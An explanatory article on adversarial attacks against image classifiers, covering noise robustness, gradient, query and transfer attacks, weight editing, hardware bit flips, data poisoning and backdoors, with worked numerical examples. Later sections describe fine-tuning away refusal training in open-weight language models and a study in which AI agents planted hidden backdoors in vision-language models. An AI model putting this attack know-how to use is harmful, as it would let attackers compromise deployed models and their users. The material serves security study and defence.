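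MNIST digits are an exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes to them but got only 78.2% of pictures right in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, it got 27.5% right and the ordinary network 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

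### Errors on easy pictures

If adversarial examples were just ordinary errors that someone had searched for, we would expect both to occur on the same kind of image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with a model that had to decide whether a computer-drawn curve crossed itself. Because a program drew each curve from a list of numbers, they could compute the correct answer for any curve and estimate its distance from the true class boundary, where a small change to the curve creates or removes a crossing.

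Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million pictures, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its ordinary errors were mostly on hard cases. About 53% of them were within the smallest distance from the true boundary that the researchers measured, compared with 6% of all pictures. A pixel attack that was very hard to see then cut accuracy to 12.86%. The errors it caused were spread over easy and hard pictures alike, and many were on curves that obviously crossed themselves.

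The equivalent road-sign classifier would normally fail only on signs nearly hidden by snow, but an attacker could make it fail on a clean sign in good light. Its ordinary test errors would not reveal this vulnerability.

The attack was much less effective when it could only redraw the curve, not alter individual pixels. The strongest version left accuracy at 94.8%. Nearly all the successful pixel attacks had therefore produced pictures that the drawing program would never make and that the network had learned nothing about.

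Noise training fills some of this unexplored space. After Kindermans and Staats added noise with σ = 0.08 to the training pictures, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary. This strongly supports a link between noise and attacks, but the conditions were unusually good, with perfect labels and about 55 times as many training pictures as ImageNet. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the pictures and kept the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They do not expect the defence to keep working as pictures grow, because the space around the data that noise has to cover grows exponentially. Noise training was also much less effective when Ford and colleagues tried it on photographs.

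### Better in noise, worse in fog

Gaussian noise is not the most important natural perturbation on a road. Ford and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on a version of the Hendrycks and Dietterich corruption test. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy over five strengths of each corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) |
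|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average over the test | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Both methods improve the average, but either one could easily make a classifier worse for use in a foggy country. At the strongest fog setting, accuracy falls from 76.6% with ordinary training to 44.2% with adversarial training and 38.0% with noise training.

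Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute much of this pattern to the scale of the changes. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, which varies from one pixel to the next. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect broad variations across the whole picture. Both training methods make a network ignore fine detail and rely on the broad variations, so it does badly when fog disturbs them. To test this, they added noise of a fixed total size but confined it to one scale. When the noise varied very gradually across the picture, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained with either method. Those two networks did far better than the ordinary one when the noise was fine-grained.

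This explanation is incomplete, because matching the scale of a corruption is not enough to prepare a model for it. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on artificial noise with the same mix of fine and broad variation as fog. Its accuracy in the strongest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. AutoAugment, which applies a more varied set of edits to the training pictures, improved performance on nearly all the corruptions.

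On ImageNet photographs, adversarial training can lower even the average accuracy on corrupted images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1% for one network design and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a larger one. Training the first design with noise instead raised its accuracy to 49.4%. Noise training also raised accuracy under an attack that makes very small changes to the image, from 18.1% to 28.1%, but this was far below the 58.5% that an adversarially trained network reached.

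Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trace part of the disagreement between such studies to the training budget. Other studies had taken networks trained to resist strong attacks and tested them on corruptions without adjusting the budget. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of ε = 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 73.8% with the usual ε = 8. At the larger budget, the network loses so much accuracy on clean pictures that it does worse on corrupted ones too. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the best at handling corruptions. With 100 classes from ImageNet, even a carefully chosen budget raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by less than one point, from 47.5% to 48.4%.

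*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports the same pattern for single corruptions. Accuracy in Gaussian noise was 28.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% at the smallest of six adversarial training budgets and 72.5% at the largest. In fog, the smallest budget raised accuracy slightly, from 72.4% with ordinary training to 74.4%, but the largest lowered it to 52.5%.

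The two kinds of robustness are more closely related among networks that have all had adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 and found that those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to have higher accuracy on every corruption except reduced contrast. This can help someone choose a design, but it does not show that adversarial training itself helps with those corruptions, because all the networks received it.

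### Photographs that nobody altered

Robustness to noise or attacks turns out to be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new place. Adding fog by computer edits an existing picture, but a self-driving car in a new town encounters different signposts, backgrounds and light.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. More accurate models do better on almost every test, so the researchers first used scores on the standard test to predict how accurate an ordinary model would be on new photographs. They call any accuracy above this prediction "effective robustness". Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs, correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Training on larger and more varied collections of pictures was the only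 method that helped across several sets of new photographs, and it did not always work.

Adversarially trained models had an advantage on neighbouring frames of a video, which look almost identical to people but can get different answers from a model. On one such test, they scored an average of 6.7 points higher than predicted from their standard accuracy. But their standard accuracy was so much lower that, among models of one common design, they still scored 8.5 points lower than ordinary models. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model scored 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

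Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why with a linear model. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to the shape of a stop sign, and an attacker must keep the square root of the summed squared changes within a limit ε. The attacker can then shift the model's score by up to ε. If the model instead gives a weight of 0.5 to the shape and 0.5 to a junction in the background, which usually accompanies a stop sign, the attacker has to split the changes between the two and can shift the score by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or 0.71ε. Using the background makes the model harder to attack but more likely to miss a stop sign in the middle of a straight road. If ε instead limits the largest change to any one number, the attacker can change both features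 by ε at once, so using the background doesn't make the model harder to attack unless background features vary on a larger scale.

Tests on 20 adversarially trained networks mostly supported this. On ImageNet-C, where the backgrounds still match the objects, accuracy fell only in proportion to the loss on clean pictures. It fell by more than that on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds often do not match. Moayeri and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7% and a strongly adversarially trained network's by 18.9%.

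### Larger and newer models

Most of these networks are small by current standards. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven sets of pictures, including large vision transformers, the type of network behind most current image models. They measured accuracy under attack and the probability of a correct answer after a small random change. In most cases, adversarial training improved both measures more than methods designed specifically for random changes did, though those methods kept more accuracy on clean pictures. Training a model to withstand small random changes therefore does not ensure that it will also withstand an attacker.

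The best training for withstanding noise still differs slightly from the best training for withstanding an attacker. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate several attacked versions of each picture and give less weight to those with the highest loss, so that the model does not concentrate on rare extremes. This consistently improved robustness to random changes.

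Fewer experiments test both kinds of robustness in the same vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. Saxena and colleagues describe research on attacks against these models as separate from research on corruptions. According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), the models cope fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because, like other recent image models, they were trained on so many examples. If that is the reason, the benefit would probably not extend to attacks, since a picture designed against one particular model is unlikely to resemble anything in its training data.

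The clearest recent comparison involves CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions and that many larger systems use to process images. Researchers have made "robust CLIP" versions by giving it further adversarial training. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models and found that the robust versions were less accurate than ordinary CLIP both on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A (34.2%) and on photographs of objects labelled with a misleading word (31.6%). Attaching a misleading label is itself an attack, so the extra training had made the model more vulnerable to one kind of attacker. The comparison covers three ordinary and six robust models, however, and other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The best results overall came from SigLIP 2, a newer model without adversarial fine-tuning.

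### Which inferences are safe?

If a classifier makes errors on pictures with added Gaussian noise, the manufacturer should assume that an attacker can find errors much closer to the clean pictures. The theorem proves this for noisy pictures, and the measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support it for clean ones well enough to plan on.

A model that makes no errors in a noise test may still fail against an attacker. If a tester tries 3,000 noisy pictures and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. At σ = 0.1, even a linear model with that error rate would have an error at a distance of 0.31, which is far less than the noise moves the picture. A real network could have a much closer error, as in the panda example.

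Models that become more resistant to small attacks usually also become more accurate on noisy images, and often on blurred ones. Ford and colleagues therefore suggest checking new defences by measuring accuracy on noisy images. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that fails this check is suspect, although the MNIST network shows that a model can fail it and still resist small changes.

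The manufacturer has to test fog, poor contrast and new places each directly, and a result may not carry over even to a slightly different version of the same condition. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures with Gaussian noise, and it got 57% of the test pictures right at the strongest noise setting. It got 10% right on the published copies of those pictures, which have the same noise but are saved as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets.

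## What can an attacker do with access to the weights?

An attacker who can read the weights can calculate how every pixel in a picture affects the model's loss, which makes a damaging change easy to find. Similar attacks often still work without the weights, but they need many queries or a larger change to the picture. An attacker who can also change the weights may be able to cause errors without altering the picture.

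### Following the gradient

The standard way to use the weights for evasion is projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack with which Ford and colleagues looked for the nearest errors. It raises the loss in small steps without leaving the budget ε. If xₜ is the picture after t rounds, the next round gives

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y, xₜ, w))).

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which pulls back any value that has moved further than ε.

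Suppose a simple classifier reduces each sign to two numbers between 0 and 1: the amount of red, x₁, and the amount of white, x₂. It computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and gives "stop" a score of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It outputs "stop" if z is above zero and "speed limit" if z is below zero.

A clean stop sign has x = (0.60, 0.50), so z = 0.40, the score for "stop" is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.60) × (4, −2), or about (−1.6, 0.8), so reducing red or increasing white would raise the loss. With a step of α = 0.05, the attacker moves x to (0.55, 0.55). Now z = 0.10 and the loss is 0.64, but the answer is still "stop".

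A second step leads to (0.50, 0.60). If the budget is ε = 0.08, both numbers have changed by more than the budget allows, so the projection moves them back to (0.52, 0.58). At that point z = −0.08, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because this budget limits each number separately. White has half as much influence as red, but the attacker can change it by the same amount without reducing the change to red. The largest possible change in z is ε × (4 + 2), so any budget above 0.40/6, or about 0.067, is enough to fool this classifier. If the budget instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, the attacker steps along the gradient itself.

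The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an older attack, takes a single step, which is enough for a linear model because the gradient always points in the same direction. In a neural network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so several small steps usually find a higher loss. They can still stop at a local maximum and miss an error within the budget.

The attacker can adapt the same procedure to other goals. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 50", lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for "stop". The attacker can also optimise one pattern over many pictures at once to find a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that makes the model misclassify most pictures. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks with printed objects, such as glasses frames that mislead face recognition. A printed pattern has to work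 from different angles and in different light, so the attacker simulates many views and follows the average gradient. An attacker with the weights needs one more gradient calculation for each extra view.

An attacker who can read the weights has a serious advantage even against models trained to resist attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with a budget of ε = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. These networks classified between 50% and 72% of clean images correctly, but twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 5 reduced the accuracy of each to below 13%.

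### Scores without weights

Some attackers cannot read the weights but can submit pictures and see the score for each class. They can still compute the loss from the score for the correct class, and they can measure the slope of the loss by making small changes to a picture.

In the two-number classifier, raising x₁ from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a loss of 0.497, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 0.529. The difference divided by 0.02 is about −1.6, the same as the first entry of the gradient. Two more queries give the second entry, and the attacker can then take the same step as with the weights.

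This is practical for an input of two numbers but not for a photograph. At two queries per number, one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 32 × 32 pixel color image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 one. Twenty steps on the larger image would take about six million queries.

Practical attacks save queries by estimating the gradient roughly. One approach measures the loss with a random pattern added to the whole image, then with the same pattern subtracted from the original, and uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. The attacker repeats this with other patterns and averages them, weighting each by its slope. The result can be far from the true gradient and still point in a direction that increases the loss. In random-walk methods, the attacker proposes a change without estimating a gradient, keeps it if the score for the correct class falls, and discards it otherwise.

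### Labels only

If the service returns only the final label, the attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to the input. For example, the label is "stop" at both (0.61, 0.50) and (0.59, 0.50). Small changes are informative only near the boundary between two labels, so the attacker first has to find that boundary.

The attacker can start from any picture that the classifier already mislabels and move it towards the clean stop sign. Suppose the starting picture is (0.10, 0.50), which the classifier labels "speed limit". Halfway to the clean picture, at (0.35, 0.50), the label is still "speed limit", so the boundary lies between that point and the clean picture. The attacker keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary. After ten queries, they know that the label changes at x₁ = 0.50, to within 0.0005.

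This picture is 0.10 away from the clean one, which exceeds the budget of 0.08, so the attacker moves along the boundary, trying small random steps and keeping those that stay on the "speed limit" side and come closer to the clean picture. The walk ends near (0.533, 0.567), where each number has changed by 0.067, within the budget. The Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, used such a random walk. Later methods need fewer queries because they either use the labels of several nearby points to estimate the boundary's orientation or search for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

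Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is far fewer than measuring every pixel would take, but many more than the twenty gradient calculations in a typical PGD attack. The attacker also has to repeat the queries for each new image, unless the same change works there too.

An attacker who holds printed signs in front of their own car could make 1,000 queries in about 17 minutes, at one per second. It would probably take longer in practice, because the angle and light vary slightly between attempts, and so would the label near the decision boundary. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change may need hardly any queries, as with the lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits.

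### No queries at all

An attacker who can neither read the weights nor query the model can build an attack on a surrogate model of their own and hope that it transfers to the target model. They have the surrogate's weights, so they can run PGD on it. The attack often transfers because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, so an image pushed across one model's boundary may well be across another's. Universal perturbations also transfer between network designs, which Vassilev and colleagues take as a sign that the boundaries are similar.

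Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, conclude that keeping a model's weights and query access private does not protect it effectively. They tested an attacker who didn't know the target's design or weights and never saw its outputs. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10, an attack built on a fully trained surrogate cut the accuracy of five target models to between 16% and 27%.

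Miller and Vosoughi then stopped training the surrogate early. Although this made the surrogate a less accurate classifier, the same attack now reduced the targets' accuracy to between 2% and 6%. They attribute this to the shape of the loss. A fully trained network's loss has many small peaks that other networks do not share, and an attack that climbs one of them works only on the surrogate. An undertrained network has a smoother loss, so the attack is more likely to work on the target too. The attacker can find the best time to stop training by testing the attack on other models of their own, without querying the target.

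On ImageNet the benefit was less consistent. With one design as the surrogate, stopping early lowered a target's accuracy from 17.1% to 5.3%, but attacks made with a small design meant for phones transferred about equally well either way. In all these tests the surrogates were trained on the same standard image datasets as the targets, which not every attacker could arrange.

### Robust models as surrogates

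Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training changes how well a model serves as a surrogate. They had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 designs. Testing every pair would have required more than 5,000 tests, so they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of ε = 16 and made no queries to the targets. Their attack, which is related to PGD, sums gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image. It takes about seven times as long as twenty-step PGD but transfers better.

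The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The figures for clean pictures are averages calculated from the individual results.

| Attack built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean pictures) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.09% | 32.88% |

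Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates did more damage than attacks built on ordinary ones, by about 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 points against adversarially trained targets. Adversarial training therefore protected the targets fairly well from attacks built on ordinary models, but poorly from attacks built on adversarially trained models.

Awad and colleagues stress that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to attacks built on one another. The models' accuracies on clean data weaken this claim somewhat. Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates lower accuracy by about 51 points for adversarially trained targets and 52 for ordinary ones. The adversarially trained targets end up less accurate under attack largely because they are less accurate on clean data.

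A budget of 16 is eight times the ε = 2 that the targets were trained to withstand, so the experiment tests what happens when an attacker exceeds the training limit, as many real attackers can. It does not show that adversarial training fails within that limit.

To explain the difference between surrogates, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version of the same network relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the adversarially trained network has to disturb the bird's shape, which most other networks also use, whereas an attack on the ordinary one can succeed by disturbing fine details that matter only to that network. Adversarially trained targets also rely on shape and largely ignore the fine detail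 that attacks on ordinary networks disturb, which fits the large gap in the first column of the table.

This account is plausible, but it rests on maps of a few example images. Adversarial training may also smooth the loss, much as stopping training early does in Miller and Vosoughi's experiments, and the maps cannot separate the two explanations.

Ordinary surrogates sometimes did better when they were closely related to the target. An attack built on the ordinary version of DenseNet121 left the larger, ordinary DenseNet201 with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for an attack built on the adversarially trained version. An attacker who knows which family of networks the manufacturer uses should therefore pick an ordinary surrogate from that family. Otherwise, an adversarially trained surrogate would work better, and Awad and colleagues have published theirs. Their four designs are small,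 with between 3.5 and 8.1 million weights, compared with 119 million in the largest target.

### Changing the weights

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged and look for inputs that it gets wrong. An attacker who can change the weights can create new errors.

One way is to continue the training. The attacker collects examples D′ of the behaviour they want and repeatedly applies the ordinary training step,

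w ← w − η ∇L(D′, w),

where η is the size of the step and the gradient is now taken with respect to the weights. Anyone can do this to an open-weight language model, which is a model whose weights the developer has published. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, that training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and further training on examples of compliance can undo it.

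An edited language model can be useful to the attacker even if no one else installs it, unlike an edited copy of the road-sign classifier, which affects no one's car. A person who wants help with something dangerous only needs a copy that will answer their requests. An attacker who wants to harm other users has to get the altered model to them, for example by publishing it under a name similar to the original's.

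The attacker can also edit the weights directly. In the two-number classifier, changing the constant from −1 to −1.5 lowers z by 0.5 for every picture. The clean stop sign at (0.60, 0.50) now has z = −0.10, so it is classified as "speed limit". Signs with plenty of red are still classified as "stop", and no speed limit sign changes its label. A large network has too many weights for anyone to work out which ones to change just by looking at them. But researchers have developed methods for updating single facts in a language model, and others have shown that such edits can also insert misinformation.

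*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100.

AI agents can now make such edits. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in five open-weight vision-language models. Three of the models screen pictures for harmful content, and the other two read text in documents. The paper assumes the attacker is either someone who downloads a model, alters it and republishes it, or an insider who can tamper with a model already in use.

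The triggers were too faint for a person to see. They made the screening models pass 93% to 100% of the pictures they would otherwise have flagged, and made the document models produce the attacker's chosen text in 78% to 100% of cases. Performance on clean pictures hardly changed. Each model cost less than $30 to alter. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the runs.

Dabholkar and colleagues also gave an agent read-only access to the weights, without letting it run the models or see the originals. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, so reading the weights can help defenders as well. However, the agents that planted the backdoors had instructions to preserve normal performance but none to hide their edits from an auditor. An attacker who expected the audit might be harder to detect.

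### Faults in the hardware

A model in use is also held in a computer's memory, where an attacker may be able to change it without touching the file on disk. Memory stores each weight as a row of bits, and flipping a single bit can greatly change the weight's value. In a common 16-bit format, one flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

Rowhammer flips bits in memory by accessing some rows so rapidly that it disturbs neighbouring rows. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same hardware, as when several customers share a machine, but doesn't need permission to write to the model's memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, where the flips lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

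Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flips, is an obvious but incomplete countermeasure. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an attack called GPUThor that defeats error correction on NVIDIA workstation processors with this type of memory. On one of them, the attack then gained full control of the host computer.

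In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a study with NVIDIA of a more privileged attacker. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes its central assumption, that a "sufficiently privileged component" of the system can alter a model in memory after the normal checks are complete. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers remotely changed a model's weights and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In a second demonstration, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute.

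NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium sells hardware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. An attacker with that much control over a server could also rewrite the chatbot's answers on their way to the user. The attacker would change the weights instead to hide the attack, because according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the compromise can remain outside the view of traditional security controls. The car manufacturer therefore needs to check the weights file before loading it, but this check does not guarantee that the classifier is still the same an hour later.

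### Cheaper with the weights, or impossible without them

Reading the weights mostly makes evasion easier. Awad and colleagues attacked the same eight adversarially trained targets both with the targets' own weights and through surrogates, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much easier. The table gives averages over the eight targets.

| Attacker's access | Budget (ε) | Accuracy under attack |
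|---|---|---|
| Target's own weights | 1 | 50.6% |
| Target's own weights | 2 | 36.4% |
| Target's own weights | 5 | 10.1% |
| Ordinary surrogates only | 16 | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates only | 16 | 13.2% |

An attacker using ordinary surrogates needed a budget of 16 to do about as much damage as an attacker with the weights did with a budget of 1. With adversarially trained surrogates, the attacker needed only about three times the budget required with the weights. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tests used different attack methods and different numbers of pictures, but the differences in budget are large.

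The weights also let an attacker test an attack in private. Somebody with an exact copy of the road-sign classifier can try a sticker in thousands of simulated views and know fairly well whether it will work on a real road. If the attacker has to test it by querying the operator's model, the operator may notice. An attacker with only a surrogate model doesn't learn whether the sticker fools the real classifier until a car drives past it.

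An attacker who can change a model's weights can choose what error it makes and which input triggers it, which neither queries nor surrogate models allow. For example, they can make the model fail on a road sign that nobody has altered. With only the ability to submit inputs, an attacker is limited to errors the model already makes, and fails if there are none within their budget. Adversarial training doesn't protect against changes to the weights, because the attacker can overwrite its effects. Someone who controls the training data can plant some of the same behaviours without access to the weights, but only if the model is later trained on that data.

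## What can an attacker do with access to the training data?

An attacker who can read the training data can train a copy of the model and use it to prepare an evasion attack. Having the actual data reduces guesswork, but similar data from elsewhere is often good enough. Changing the training data lets an attacker make the finished model fail in ways it otherwise would not. In experiments on language models, 250 planted documents were enough to cause such failures, even when the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

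### A surrogate trained on the same photographs

If the manufacturer's labelled photographs leak but the weights stay secret, the attacker can pick an architecture, train a surrogate on the photographs and run PGD on it, as in the previous section. The attacker also learns from the photographs the exact list of classes, how the staff labelled borderline cases, and how many examples of each sign there are.

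Demontis and colleagues worked out how much of an attack survives the move from surrogate to target. Suppose the change is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, and ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The best attack on the surrogate then moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient ĝ. If g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two, the target's loss rises by

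Δℓ = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ.

An attacker with the target's own weights would raise it by ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps. The two-number classifier in the previous section has weights of 4 for red and −2 for white. If a surrogate has weights of 3 and −3, cos θ is 0.95, so the attack keeps 95% of the white-box effect. With weights of 1 and −3, it keeps 71%.

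Training the surrogate on the same photographs as the target should help the attacker because it tends to bring the two models' gradients closer together. The size of the target's gradient also matters, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The surrogate's stability, meaning how little its loss depends on the particular sample of photographs, matters too.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 pictures and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They never queried the target, but the attacks still transferred. When they trained the surrogates on only a fifth of those pictures, the targets' error rates were similar. Simpler surrogates, trained with a heavier penalty for complexity, worked better on average because their loss was smoother and more stable. The main findings also held for classifiers that detect malicious Android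 apps.

An attacker can replace the target's training data with about a thousand of their own images, at least when the task is to tell two digits apart. Recognizing road signs in all weather would probably require more images.

### When the attacker's data come from somewhere else

Demontis and colleagues drew both sets of digits from one collection, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. Most studies of transfer make it easier still. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) object in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* that earlier work mainly gives the attacker and victim the same dataset, as in the ImageNet experiments of the previous section.

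Alecci and colleagues trained 72 classifiers, each to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 pictures through Google and 10,000 through Bing. They also varied the network design and the proportion of the two classes in the training data, then ran almost 13,000 tests.

Attacks computed from gradients did much worse, and nearly failed, when the surrogate and the target had different network designs. One attack, built to transfer between models, succeeded nearly every time on the men-or-women task in four of the eight combinations of conditions. It did best when the designs matched, whether or not the pictures came from the same search engine.

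The evidence on the source of the pictures is weaker. On the men-or-women task, surrogates trained on Bing pictures did more damage to Google-trained targets than surrogates trained on Google pictures did to Bing-trained targets. But the Google-trained targets were less accurate even before the attack, which may explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from having the target's own pictures.

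Class balance had a clearer effect. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, pictures of that class were easy to attack, and it was very hard to disguise a picture of the common class as the rare one. If this carries over to road signs, an attacker who has seen the manufacturer's data could identify the rare signs and try those first.

Alecci and colleagues also dispute the advice to use simple surrogates, because they found no consistent advantage in doing so. However, they measured complexity by the number of weights and compared three network designs. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, and warn against comparing it across algorithms. Both findings can be right. An attacker who has chosen a design should keep the surrogate simple, but this advice doesn't help to choose the design.

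An attack can work even when the surrogate and target models share no classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes one that first matches the surrogate's classes to corresponding classes in the target, then uses closely related classes as stand-ins to make the target give a chosen wrong answer.

For evasion, then, knowing the target's architecture seems to be worth more than having its photographs.

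### How poisoned examples move a boundary

An attacker who poisons the data has a harder calculation to make. Each change to a training picture also changes the weights that training produces. Demontis and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

maximise L(D_val, w\*) over x′, where w\* minimises L(D ∪ {(x′, y)}, w).

Here x′ is the poisoned picture, y is its label, and D_val is a set of clean pictures on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker has to predict how training on x′ will change the model and choose the x′ that does the most damage.

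Suppose a classifier distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs using only the amount of red in each picture. It is trained on 100 stop signs with an average red value of 0.60 and 100 speed limit signs with an average of 0.20, and its threshold is set halfway between, at 0.40. An attacker then adds ten bright red pictures with a value of 1.00 to the training data and labels them "speed limit". This raises the average for speed limit signs to 0.27 and the threshold to about 0.44, so the classifier now mislabels every stop sign with a red value between 0.40 and 0.44.

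*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, calls this indiscriminate poisoning because it aims to raise the error rate on clean inputs in general. Its drawbacks for the attacker are that anyone who tests the finished model on clean pictures will see the damage, and that flexible models resist it fairly well. Demontis and colleagues poisoned up to 20% of the training data for several kinds of classifier. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quite robust, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. A model with enough capacity can probably learn the poisoned examples as exceptions without moving the rest of its boundary. The red-only classifier can't do this because it has only one threshold to adjust.

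The best surrogate model for poisoning also differs from the best one for evasion. An attacker who doesn't know the target model's details generally does best to prepare the poison on a surrogate about as complex as the target, so that both models respond to the poison in similar ways.

### Poison with correct labels

The second kind in the survey by Cinà and colleagues is targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify particular inputs without affecting its other predictions. It can succeed even if the manufacturer's staff check every label.

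Suppose the attacker wants cars to misread the stop sign at one junction. A neural network turns a picture into a list of internal features, then uses them to assign a class. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a speed limit sign and alters its pixels slightly until its features nearly match those of the stop sign at the junction. The staff who label the training data still see a speed limit sign and label it as one. Training then teaches the model to associate these features with speed limit signs, so it classifies the real stop sign as one too. Researchers call this method feature collision.

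The attacker has to know roughly how the model computes its features. This is easiest when the manufacturer starts from a public model, keeps the part that computes features and retrains only the final step. The attacker also needs to know in advance what the camera will see at the junction, because an attack prepared for one stop sign is not expected to work on another. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on such knowledge of the test inputs, though earlier papers had not listed it among their assumptions.

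### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor avoids this last restriction, because the attacker can add the trigger to any sign. The trigger can be a patch that replaces a few pixels, such as the blue square in the first section. Other triggers blend a faint pattern into the whole picture or warp the picture slightly. A trigger can also be a natural feature of the scene, such as sunglasses on a face.

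Training repeatedly pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen label, and the model learns this connection as it would any other useful one. The poisoned pictures don't train the model to change its answer on signs without the trigger, so a test on clean photographs can't reveal the backdoor, however many the manufacturer uses.

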